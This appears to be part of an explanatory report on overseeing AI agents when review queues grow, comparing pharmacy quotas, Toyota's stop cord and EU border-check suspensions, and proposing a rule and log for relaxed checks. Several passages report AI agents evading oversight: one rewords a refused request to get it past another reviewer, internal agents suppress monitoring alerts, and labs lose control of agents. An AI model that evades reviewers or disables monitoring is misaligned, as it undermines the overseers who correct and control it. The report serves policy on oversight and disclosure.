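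Malone and colleagues found that the risk of dispensing a dangerous drug combination rose 3 percent for each extra prescription a pharmacist filled per hour. If that effect is causal and compounds, a pharmacy that fills 20 prescriptions an hour could cut the risk by roughly a quarter by adding a second pharmacist.

### Removing speed targets

Since January 2022, California has tried to remove the pressure at its source by forbidding chain pharmacies to set quotas for pharmacists and technicians (Senate Bill 362). A quota here means a fixed number or formula against which the company measures how often an individual performs a task, such as filling a prescription. The company may still measure a whole pharmacy's revenue.

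The ban would cover a target of 20 prescriptions an hour for each pharmacist. It may not cover a staffing formula like the one CVS allegedly used, which could leave a pharmacist with too little time even if no one had a personal target.

A second law (Assembly Bill 1286), in force since January 2024, lets the pharmacist in charge decide how many staff the pharmacy needs to work safely. The pharmacist on duty can adjust staffing if the pharmacist in charge isn't available. A pharmacist who sees an immediate danger to patients or staff must tell the store's management. If management doesn't resolve the danger within 24 hours, the state pharmacy board must be notified.

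There is little evidence on whether either law has reduced errors. The second law also made community pharmacies report medication errors to an outside body, so no comparable count exists from before the quota ban. Reported errors may well rise at first because pharmacies report more of the errors they make.

An AI deployer can drop speed targets without waiting for a law. The company that set out to double merged pull requests per engineer could instead have counted the changes that were still working a month later. That measure is slower and harder to collect, but approving code unread would not improve it.

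### Letting reviewers stop the work

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix it in time. The cord is useful only if workers aren't afraid of getting in trouble for pulling it. Heathrow's managers created that kind of fear when they warned officers that extra questioning could count against them.

Reviewers need the authority to pause an AI agent, as well as to refuse a single request, so that the agent can't try again after a refusal. In the covert test described earlier, one reviewer refused a request, but the agent reworded it and got it past somebody else.

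Lamb uses a milder version of this authority. He reviews changes that other maintainers have already approved and asks for corrections before anyone merges them. In one case, several authors submitted separate patches for related database queries, and each introduced bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting the patches and began work on a general solution.

Stopping work causes delays, and some stops will be false alarms. Companies like Toyota combine the authority to stop work with many other practices, so it is hard to know how much that authority achieves by itself. A manager can at least count the stops and review later which ones were justified, without penalising people for those that weren't.

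### European rules for a lighter border check

European border law has two rules for relaxing checks when queues grow too long. The older is Article 9 of the Schengen Borders Code, which governs the external borders of Europe's passport-free area. The other applied to the Entry/Exit System (EES), which began operating in October 2025 and replaces passport stamps with a digital record for most visitors from outside the area. Officers create each visitor's file by taking biometrics (a facial image and fingerprints). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534* (2025) let countries temporarily suspend the collection of biometrics.

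| | Schengen Borders Code, Article 9 | EES regulation, Article 7(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The border guard in command at the crossing point | The member state, with no particular official named |
| When | Unforeseeable events make waits excessive, and the crossing has exhausted its staff, facilities and organisation | Exceptional circumstances make waits excessive |
| What must continue | Officers still record entries and exits, and entry checks normally take priority over exit checks | Officers still record all the usual data except biometrics |
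| Time limit | Temporary, with no fixed number of hours | Six hours, in a period that ended on 6 September 2026 |
| Reporting | Once a year, to the European Parliament and the Commission | Within six hours, to the Commission and eu-LISA, with the reason and duration |

(eu-LISA is the agency that runs the EU's large border databases.)

The code doesn't cover predictable peaks, such as a crowded Saturday in August, because it requires the circumstances to be unforeseeable. The EES regulation drops that condition and doesn't require a crossing to use up its other resources first. According to The Local (2026), the Commission presented the option as a way to "cover the summer peak". That made it partly a substitute for summer staff and equipment.

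The regulation sensibly limits a suspension to a particular crossing point and to one part of the check. Officers still create a record, so the authorities can later identify the visitors whose files lack biometrics.

Other parts of the regulation are weaker. It doesn't define an "excessive" wait, just as nobody defined a queue of "reasonable length" for the pilot at Heathrow. A country needs no approval to suspend the full check and has six hours to notify the Commission, so even a suspension of the maximum six hours can end before the Commission learns of it. According to The Portugal News (2026), countries could also renew a suspension, so the full check didn't necessarily resume after six hours.

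Countries' power to skip the biometric check was due to last 90 days after the system's gradual introduction ended in April 2026. It would be extended automatically by 60 days if fewer than 80 percent of the files created during that introduction contained biometrics. It lasted until September, so the share must have been below 80 percent. Some of the shortfall was by design, since countries didn't have to take biometrics in the first 60 days. Still, the rule gave countries more time to skip the check because they had not done it often enough.

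### How countries used the suspensions

A full EES check takes about 90 seconds, up from an average of 20 for the old passport check, according to Corry (2026) in *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY*. At those speeds, an officer who used to process 180 people an hour can process only 40. The gap should narrow as more visitors return with complete files. But a visitor who passes through during a suspension without giving biometrics must give them on a later trip, so the suspension postpones some of the work, perhaps to the next peak.

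Portugal notified the Commission of suspensions as it needed them. Greece went further and announced in April that it would suspend EES checks for British tourists, Biometric Update reports. Exempting a whole nationality is hard to reconcile with a rule about excessive waits at a particular crossing, and the Commission has said that blanket exemptions have no legal basis.

There seems to be no public count of how often countries used the option. eu-LISA's quarterly statistics for early 2026 cover refusals of entry, changes to permitted stays, and travellers exempt from fingerprinting. When a member of the UK parliament asked how often European airports had suspended the system, the government replied in the Home Office's *Immigration Controls* (2026) that it kept no record. The Commission should have a notice for every suspension, but outsiders can't check whether the circumstances were exceptional.

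It is also hard to tell who got through during the suspensions. Agence Europe reports that by 9 April the system had recorded 45 million crossings and identified 600 people as security threats, or one for every 75,000 crossings. Ten officers working at the old speed would process 10,800 people in a six-hour suspension, so only about one such suspension in seven would include someone the system would have identified as a threat. Officers might still identify some of these people from their passports. Managers would therefore get as little warning of any harm as those at Heathrow did.

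By July, airlines and airports were describing queues of up to five hours, and *Call to suspend new EU border system in peak holiday period* (Sweney, 2026) reported that planes were leaving half full. The EU refused a general suspension but acknowledged queues at 20 "difficult spots", according to *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints* (Corry, 2026). The home affairs commissioner, Magnus Brunner, suggested that too few staff or poor infrastructure might be to blame, Biometric Update reports. Officials said that no country had asked to keep the option beyond September. Within days, nine countries had asked for easier checks and, in a joint letter, called the September deadline a "serious and legitimate concern", according to *Nine European countries urge EU to ease EES border checks* (Euronews, 2026).

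The power expired on 6 September without a formal renewal. That morning the average wait was 13 minutes, though people queued for 150 minutes in Prague and 41 at Charles de Gaulle in Paris. Corry's report that day described little disruption. The next day, *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire* (Corry, 2026) cited the same Prague and Paris figures as evidence of significant delays. One morning's waits aren't enough to tell which description was right, especially without figures from the days before.

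Compliance was incomplete from the start. Rowland (2026), in *EES border checks tighten (in theory) today*, reported that the port of Dover had yet to begin biometric checks. According to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Lets Nine Schengen Countries Delay Full EES Biometric Checks* (2026), news emerged the following week that Brussels had informally allowed France, Germany, Italy and six other countries to keep suspending biometrics at some crossings. Corry (2026), in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*, adds that there was no fixed new deadline. Monitor's *Biometrija na mejah EU do nadaljnjega zamrznjena!*, a Slovenian report, goes further, saying the nine would not collect the mandatory biometrics until the technology worked flawlessly. It also reports that Ryanair wanted a formal extension to April 2027.

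A formal extension would have been better than the informal permission. The six-hour limit and the duty to notify Brussels expired with the power to suspend, so it is unclear what now limits a suspension or who has to record it. The weakening was not entirely silent, because the press found out. The nine countries still lacked staff and reliable software when the power expired.

### Letting AI do part of the checking

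AI reviewers can take over some of the review work when demand peaks. Anthropic launched one such product, Claude Ship, in November 2026. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub. It is too new to judge by results.

In the earlier example, if an AI system decided 320 of the 800 daily requests during the release week, the reviewers could give each remaining request its full two minutes. The team would have to choose 320 requests that could do little harm, such as changes to a test database it can restore. It should also have people decide a random sample of those requests without seeing the AI's verdict. A person isn't always the safer choice, since the AI classifier did far better than the human approvers in Anthropic's test with planted commands.

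People still have to judge whether a change is worth making. Lamb often sees AI-written code that is correct but solves the wrong problem, or hides a symptom without fixing its cause. A reviewer who checks only whether the code works would approve it. He also says that maintainers increasingly seem to approve changes only because an agent approved them, and that code quality has suffered. Somebody also has to know the whole system, because each of the separate query patches could look reasonable by itself.

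An AI reviewer reduces the load on human reviewers only if it takes some decisions off them completely or finds faults they would otherwise have to look for. If a person still has to approve everything and has no more time than before, the AI's approval mostly makes it easier for them to approve work without reading it.

### A model rule for AI deployers

The team in the example could adopt the following rule for busy days. The thresholds are illustrative, and each deployer would need to set its own.

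1. Reviewers always open the full request. They also give the full two-minute check to any action that the company can't undo, that sends data outside it, or that changes an agent's permissions. Nobody can waive this. If reviewers can't keep up with these requests alone, the agents wait.
2. A lighter check of other requests may begin only when the oldest request has waited four hours, the team has paused its low-priority agents, and every trained reviewer on call is working. A release deadline is not a sufficient reason.
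3. The head of security approves each use and answers for it. A named deputy may do so only in the head's absence. Neither can be responsible for meeting the release date.
4. The software restores the full check at the end of the working day, even if requests are still waiting.
5. The software marks every request that passes under the lighter check, and a reviewer gives each one a full check within ten working days. The team can't use the lighter check again until this is finished.

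The first part follows the EES regulation in naming what must continue. The second part's requirement that an organisation use its other resources first comes from the Schengen Borders Code. Naming the approver prevents the authority from passing to more junior staff, as it did at Luton airport. The later review goes beyond both European rules.

Suppose 200 of the 800 requests on a busy day are of the protected kinds. They take 400 of the reviewers' 960 minutes, which leaves 56 seconds for each of the other 600. The later review of those 600 takes 20 hours. Reviewers have 2 hours and 40 minutes to spare on an ordinary day, so they can finish in eight working days.

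If the team used the lighter check for the whole release week, the later review would take 100 hours. Extra reviewers would have needed only 53 hours to make the full check possible the first time. The lighter check takes more time because people look at 3,000 requests twice, so it makes sense only when extra reviewers can't arrive in time. It appears to save time when nobody goes back to the items that passed. The rule would therefore cover one bad day, and for a planned release week the team would have to add reviewers or run fewer agents.

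If reviewers who reliably catch seeded test items find almost nothing in several later reviews, the company has grounds to make the lighter check permanent for those kinds of request.

The rule has gaps. Some harm will happen before the later review, even when the company can undo the action. Staff under pressure may label an irreversible action as reversible, so somebody outside the team should set the categories in advance. At a small company, every senior person may be responsible for the release.

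### When waiting does harm

Waiting can harm people too. Passengers miss flights, patients go without medicine, and attackers may keep using a security hole that a delayed software change would fix. A reviewer who insists on the full check for everything could do more damage than one who hurries.

In the release week, reviewers who spent the full two minutes on each request would leave 1,600 of the 4,000 undone, and clearing that backlog would take them four ordinary weeks. If 3 percent of all requests are bad and hurried reviewers catch 85 percent of them instead of 95, hurrying lets through 12 more bad requests. Hurrying does less harm only if delaying one of the 1,600 requests does, on average, more than about 1/133 as much harm as a bad approval. That may well be true for minor changes to a website, where mistakes are easy to fix, but it probably isn't for requests to export customer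 records.

The team can also move the urgent security repair to the front of the queue and give it a full check in two minutes while routine requests wait. If delaying routine requests regularly does more harm than checking them lightly would, the company should lower the written standard for them instead of declaring an emergency every month.

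## Reporting shortcuts in oversight

Under the model rule for busy days, the head of security approves a lighter check and the software marks every request that passes under it. However, the rule does not require the team to tell anyone else, and the people who might need to know differ in what they can do with the information.

Senior managers can add reviewers or postpone a release, so they need to know the same day that a lighter check has begun and why. Later, they need to know what the team found when it rechecked the approvals. A monthly total would help them notice drift, but it would come too late to be useful in a busy week.

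A regulator can compare organisations, warn others about a weakness found in one, and order changes. A quarterly log of shortcuts is usually enough for this. If a lapse has caused serious errors or probably exists at other companies, the organisation should tell the regulator within days.

Customers and researchers need to know about shortcuts in oversight so they can judge statements such as "a person approves every action". The public can't shorten a review queue, so a summary in the next system card or quarterly report is usually soon enough. But someone whose claim or application was wrongly refused needs to know as soon as the organisation finds the error, because the time to appeal may be running out.

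### From the border report to a log entry

Vine ended his 2012 investigation of the UK border with 12 recommendations, several of which suit AI oversight. He wanted ministers to set a minimum standard of checks and specify who could authorise any reduction. Staff should suspend a check only when absolutely necessary, and record how often they did so, why, and on whose authority. Ministers and senior managers should receive those records at least quarterly.

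He also wanted staff to know what to record and why, with as little bureaucracy as possible. Nobody had given them a template for logging fingerprint suspensions. Another scheme, Operation Savant, was meant to help officers cope with large numbers of arriving students. It let them admit some who lacked the required entry clearance if they seemed to meet every other condition. Vine considered this potentially unlawful, but the agency had kept no records of whom it admitted that way, so he couldn't establish whether anyone had entered unlawfully.

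An AI deployer could put the same information in a short log entry. Suppose the software team from the earlier example borrows two reviewers for its release week, so that four people can give all 800 daily requests the full two minutes each. On Wednesday the approval software fails from 9:00 to 13:00, leaving the four reviewers a combined 16 hours for that day's requests.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
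| Check | Human approval of AI agents' actions |
| Minimum standard | The reviewer opens the full request and spends two minutes on it |
| What changed | Reviewers spent an average of 56 seconds on routine requests. The 200 requests to export data, change permissions or do something irreversible got the full check |
| Period | Wednesday, 13:00 to 17:00 |
| Reason | The approval software had failed, and the oldest request had waited four hours |
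| Steps tried first | The team paused low-priority agents and called in every trained reviewer |
| Approved by | Head of security, at 13:00 |
| Items affected | 600 of the day's 800 requests, of which reviewers approved 588 and refused 12 |
| Re-reviewed | All 588 approvals, with the full check, finished six working days later |
| Found | Five requests that reviewers should have refused. Staff reversed four without loss. The fifth had switched off a nightly backup, which nobody noticed for five nights |
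| Follow-up | Changes to backups now always get the full check |
| Reported to | Operations director on the same day; board and regulator in the quarterly log |

The software can fill in the times and counts, so staff only have to write the reasons and findings. This also makes the entry harder to falsify.

The lighter check was used for 4 of the week's 40 working hours (10 percent) but covered 600 of its 4,000 requests (15 percent), so counting only hours understates how much work got the lighter check. Brodie Clark's figure of 1.8 percent for Heathrow may have had the same flaw. A log should therefore count items as well as hours.

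A disclosure also needs to specify what the organisation searched. After Anthropic reported finding three security incidents in a review of 141,006 runs, US congressman Greg Casar wrote to ask which period, models and types of test those runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there had been no other incidents (Casar, 2026).

### A filter that was off for eleven months

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 contains a real disclosure with many of the same fields. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the software that blocks help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the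 blocking and the logging, so a reviewer would have found nothing in the usual records.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

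The lapse involved an automated filter, and there is no sign that a queue or deadline caused it. The entry has no approver because nobody decided to relax the filter. But the disclosure includes the period, the number of exchanges, how they were rechecked and the result, which is more than the UK border agency could provide for many of its suspensions. The main missing figure is how much harmful material Claude Sonnet 5 would miss, which Anthropic could estimate by planting known examples among the transcripts.

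In February, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractor platforms. It now rates the risk at that time as low, and believes other unknown gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought.

### What the law requires

None of the main AI laws in Europe, California or New York generally requires an organisation to report a shortcut that caused no known harm.

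The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the checks themselves. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* points out that the article also addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it is usually right. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

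The Act's reporting duties depend on harm or danger. Article 73 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and deployers have to alert the supplier and the authorities when they identify one. A serious incident means death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A deployer whose reviewers approve 600 decisions unread may be breaking Article 26, but it doesn't have to report this unless such an incident follows or it has reason to think the system itself is dangerous.

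Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation. Skipping an important safety test could undermine it, but the developer first judges whether it has.

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest AI models, not to ordinary deployers. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives these developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident involve injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially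 greater risk of catastrophe. If a model deceived hurried reviewers in this way, the developer would have to report it even if nobody was hurt, but hurried reviewing alone is not a reportable incident.

SB 53 also covers shortcuts through the safety frameworks it requires. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, follow it, and not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. If staff skip a test the framework requires, the company has broken the law, even if no one was harmed. It doesn't have to report the skipped test, but it can't claim to have run it. The company must also publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. That rule applies when a company lowers a standard in the written framework, but not when its practice drifts and the text stays the same.

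However, the company chooses what to promise. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) covers an early dispute over whether the release of GPT-5.3 Codex broke the law. Tyler Johnston, whose group, the Midas Project, made the accusation, told Fortune that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Outsiders will probably make most such accusations while companies don't have to report their own lapses.

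New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition of an incident but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The state office that administers the law may also add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could require a log of relaxed checks without passing another law.

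| Rules | When they apply | Must a shortcut with no known harm be reported? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No, unless it gives reason to think the system is dangerous |
| EU code of practice | Now, for developers that signed | Only if it materially undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Now | No, but a large developer can't falsely claim it did the check |
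| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No, with the same ban on false claims |

Both states also require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, which matches Vine's schedule. A count of relaxed checks would fit easily into these summaries, but neither law requires one.

A test based on known harm also favours organisations that don't look for harm. The team in the sample entry knows about the missing backups only because it re-reviewed its approvals. A team that hadn't could truthfully report that it knew of no harm.

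### What outside reviewers can add

An outside reviewer can check whether a published account matches the evidence behind it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for one section of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic plans to publish such reports every three to six months, covering its safeguards as well as its models.

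The argument depended mainly on the survey described earlier, in which Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that this was not quite accurate. Five employees had at first given more worrying answers, and when Anthropic contacted them to clarify, one never directly answered the question. Anthropic still counted that person with the other 15.

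The most reassuring answer on the form was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who saw a 40 percent chance that the model could soon replace a researcher would have ticked the same box as one who saw no chance. METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, which could skew the results. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed those employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

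METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use didn't exist when the model was released.

METR published two versions of the review in May. The original lists the miscounted answer as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. The updated version lists no such problem, because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. It also drops a smaller complaint about wording. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's supporting software, and Anthropic left out that word, which slightly overstated the result.

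An appendix explains these differences, and METR (2026) recommends the original to readers. Without the original, they would see a favourable verdict on a corrected document and might not learn that Anthropic had needed to correct anything. Organisations that amend their own logs could also keep the first version.

METR began its review on 6 March, a month after the model's release, so the review could not have delayed the launch. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions and allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. METR wants to drop the general veto in future and let developers redact only sensitive information.

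Under a newer arrangement, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review, but it had not requested one for the August report, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. According to The Next Web, Anthropic did give a Claude model access to internal documents and messages and had it check the draft for misleading claims or omissions. The model took 24 minutes and criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic published the report with the criticism included, accepting it as fair and saying that with more time it would have been worth addressing in more detail.

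### Protecting the people who report

Reviewers often know about a shortcut before anyone else, but reporting it may mean admitting that they approved work without reading it. US aviation addresses a similar problem with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report their own mistakes. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

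The aviation scheme accepts reports of near misses and unsafe conditions, so people can usefully report lapses that caused no harm. But like the Houston hospital's error reports, these voluntary accounts can't measure how common lapses are.

California requires community pharmacies to report medication errors within 14 days to an organisation approved by the state pharmacy board. The reports are confidential, and the board can't discipline a pharmacy based on a report alone, though it can act on other evidence of the same error. Pharmacies don't have to report errors that staff corrected before the patient received the drug, or a skipped database search if the pharmacist still dispensed the right medicine.

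SB 53 protects AI staff mainly as whistleblowers. At the largest developers, it covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate if these employees tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law's transparency rules. Skipping a test promised in the safety framework violates those rules, so a safety engineer would be protected in reporting it even if the model turned out to be harmless.

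Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the disclosures at least quarterly, except any accused of wrongdoing in them.

The special protection doesn't cover the software team in the example, which only uses AI agents, or a contractor who tests models for a developer. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped whistleblower protections and third-party audits from the final RAISE Act.

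None of these AI rules waives penalties for people who report their own unintentional lapses, as aviation rules do for pilots. A deployer could offer this protection internally by promising not to discipline reviewers who report within a few days that they rushed a batch. The promise shouldn't cover anyone who falsified a record or knowingly approved something dangerous.

### Telling attackers when checks are weak

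A detailed public log could help an attacker. The sample entry, for example, would show that routine requests got less than a minute each on a busy afternoon. Publishing it after the re-review removes the danger from that afternoon, but a series of entries might show that checks weaken before every release, and release dates are often easy to guess.

The public version can therefore leave out the hours and thresholds and give quarterly totals, such as the number of lighter checks, the share of requests affected and the number of errors found later. The regulator can see the full log. Similarly, under SB 53, a developer may redact sensitive details from published safety documents but must describe what it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the unredacted originals for five years.

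Readers then need some assurance that the redactions don't hide anything important. For an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) received the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four AI companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. An attacker learns almost nothing from such a statement, but its reliability depends on the reviewer's access and independence.

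Combining figures from several companies protects them further but gives the public less information. California will publish anonymised annual summaries of critical safety incidents from 2027, and New York will follow in 2028. If a similar summary listed 40 relaxed checks at five developers, each might have had 8, or one might have had 36 and the others 1 each. The public could not tell which was true, though customers of a developer with 36 would want to know.

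Late reporting also delays warnings to other developers. Anthropic's August report covers events up to 15 July, a month before publication, and Mowshowitz considers even that lag long at the current pace of AI development. The filters had been working again since April, so other developers that might have had the same gap waited about four months for a warning they could have received sooner through a confidential notice to a regulator.

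### Punishing the candid

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in shows the risk of being open, because the complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the attorney general cited the company's report that agents used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had addressed the problem extensively and transparently.

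The complaint also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it alleges that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. If the allegation is right, the company got into trouble for disclosing only some of its incidents, though a rival that published nothing would have given the state less to compare.

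Suppose disclosing a lapse costs a company $1 million in lost business and legal fees, and being caught hiding it costs $10 million. If the chance of being caught is 5 percent, hiding the lapse costs $500,000 on average, so a company that cares only about money will hide it. Disclosure becomes cheaper once the chance of being caught passes 10 percent. Fines under SB 53 do little to change this, since the maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

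A regulator can encourage disclosure by waiving penalties for lapses that companies report promptly and correct, as the FAA does for pilots. It can also discourage concealment with inspections and larger fines. A waiver alone won't persuade a company that fears bad publicity more than fines. Requiring every large developer to publish the same figures would reduce that fear, because readers could compare companies instead of seeing only the one that volunteered. Anthropic's rivals have published little comparable to its disclosures, such as those about the contractor platforms and about testing Opus 4.6 under time pressure.

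Compulsory figures can still be false, and "no relaxed checks this quarter" is the easiest entry to write. Similarly, if managers inside a company treat each declared relaxation as a failure, reviewers will hurry without declaring it. An auditor can compare the log of relaxed checks with review times and the results of seeded test items. If reviewers sped up sharply in a release week and the log has no entry for that week, the auditor should ask why.
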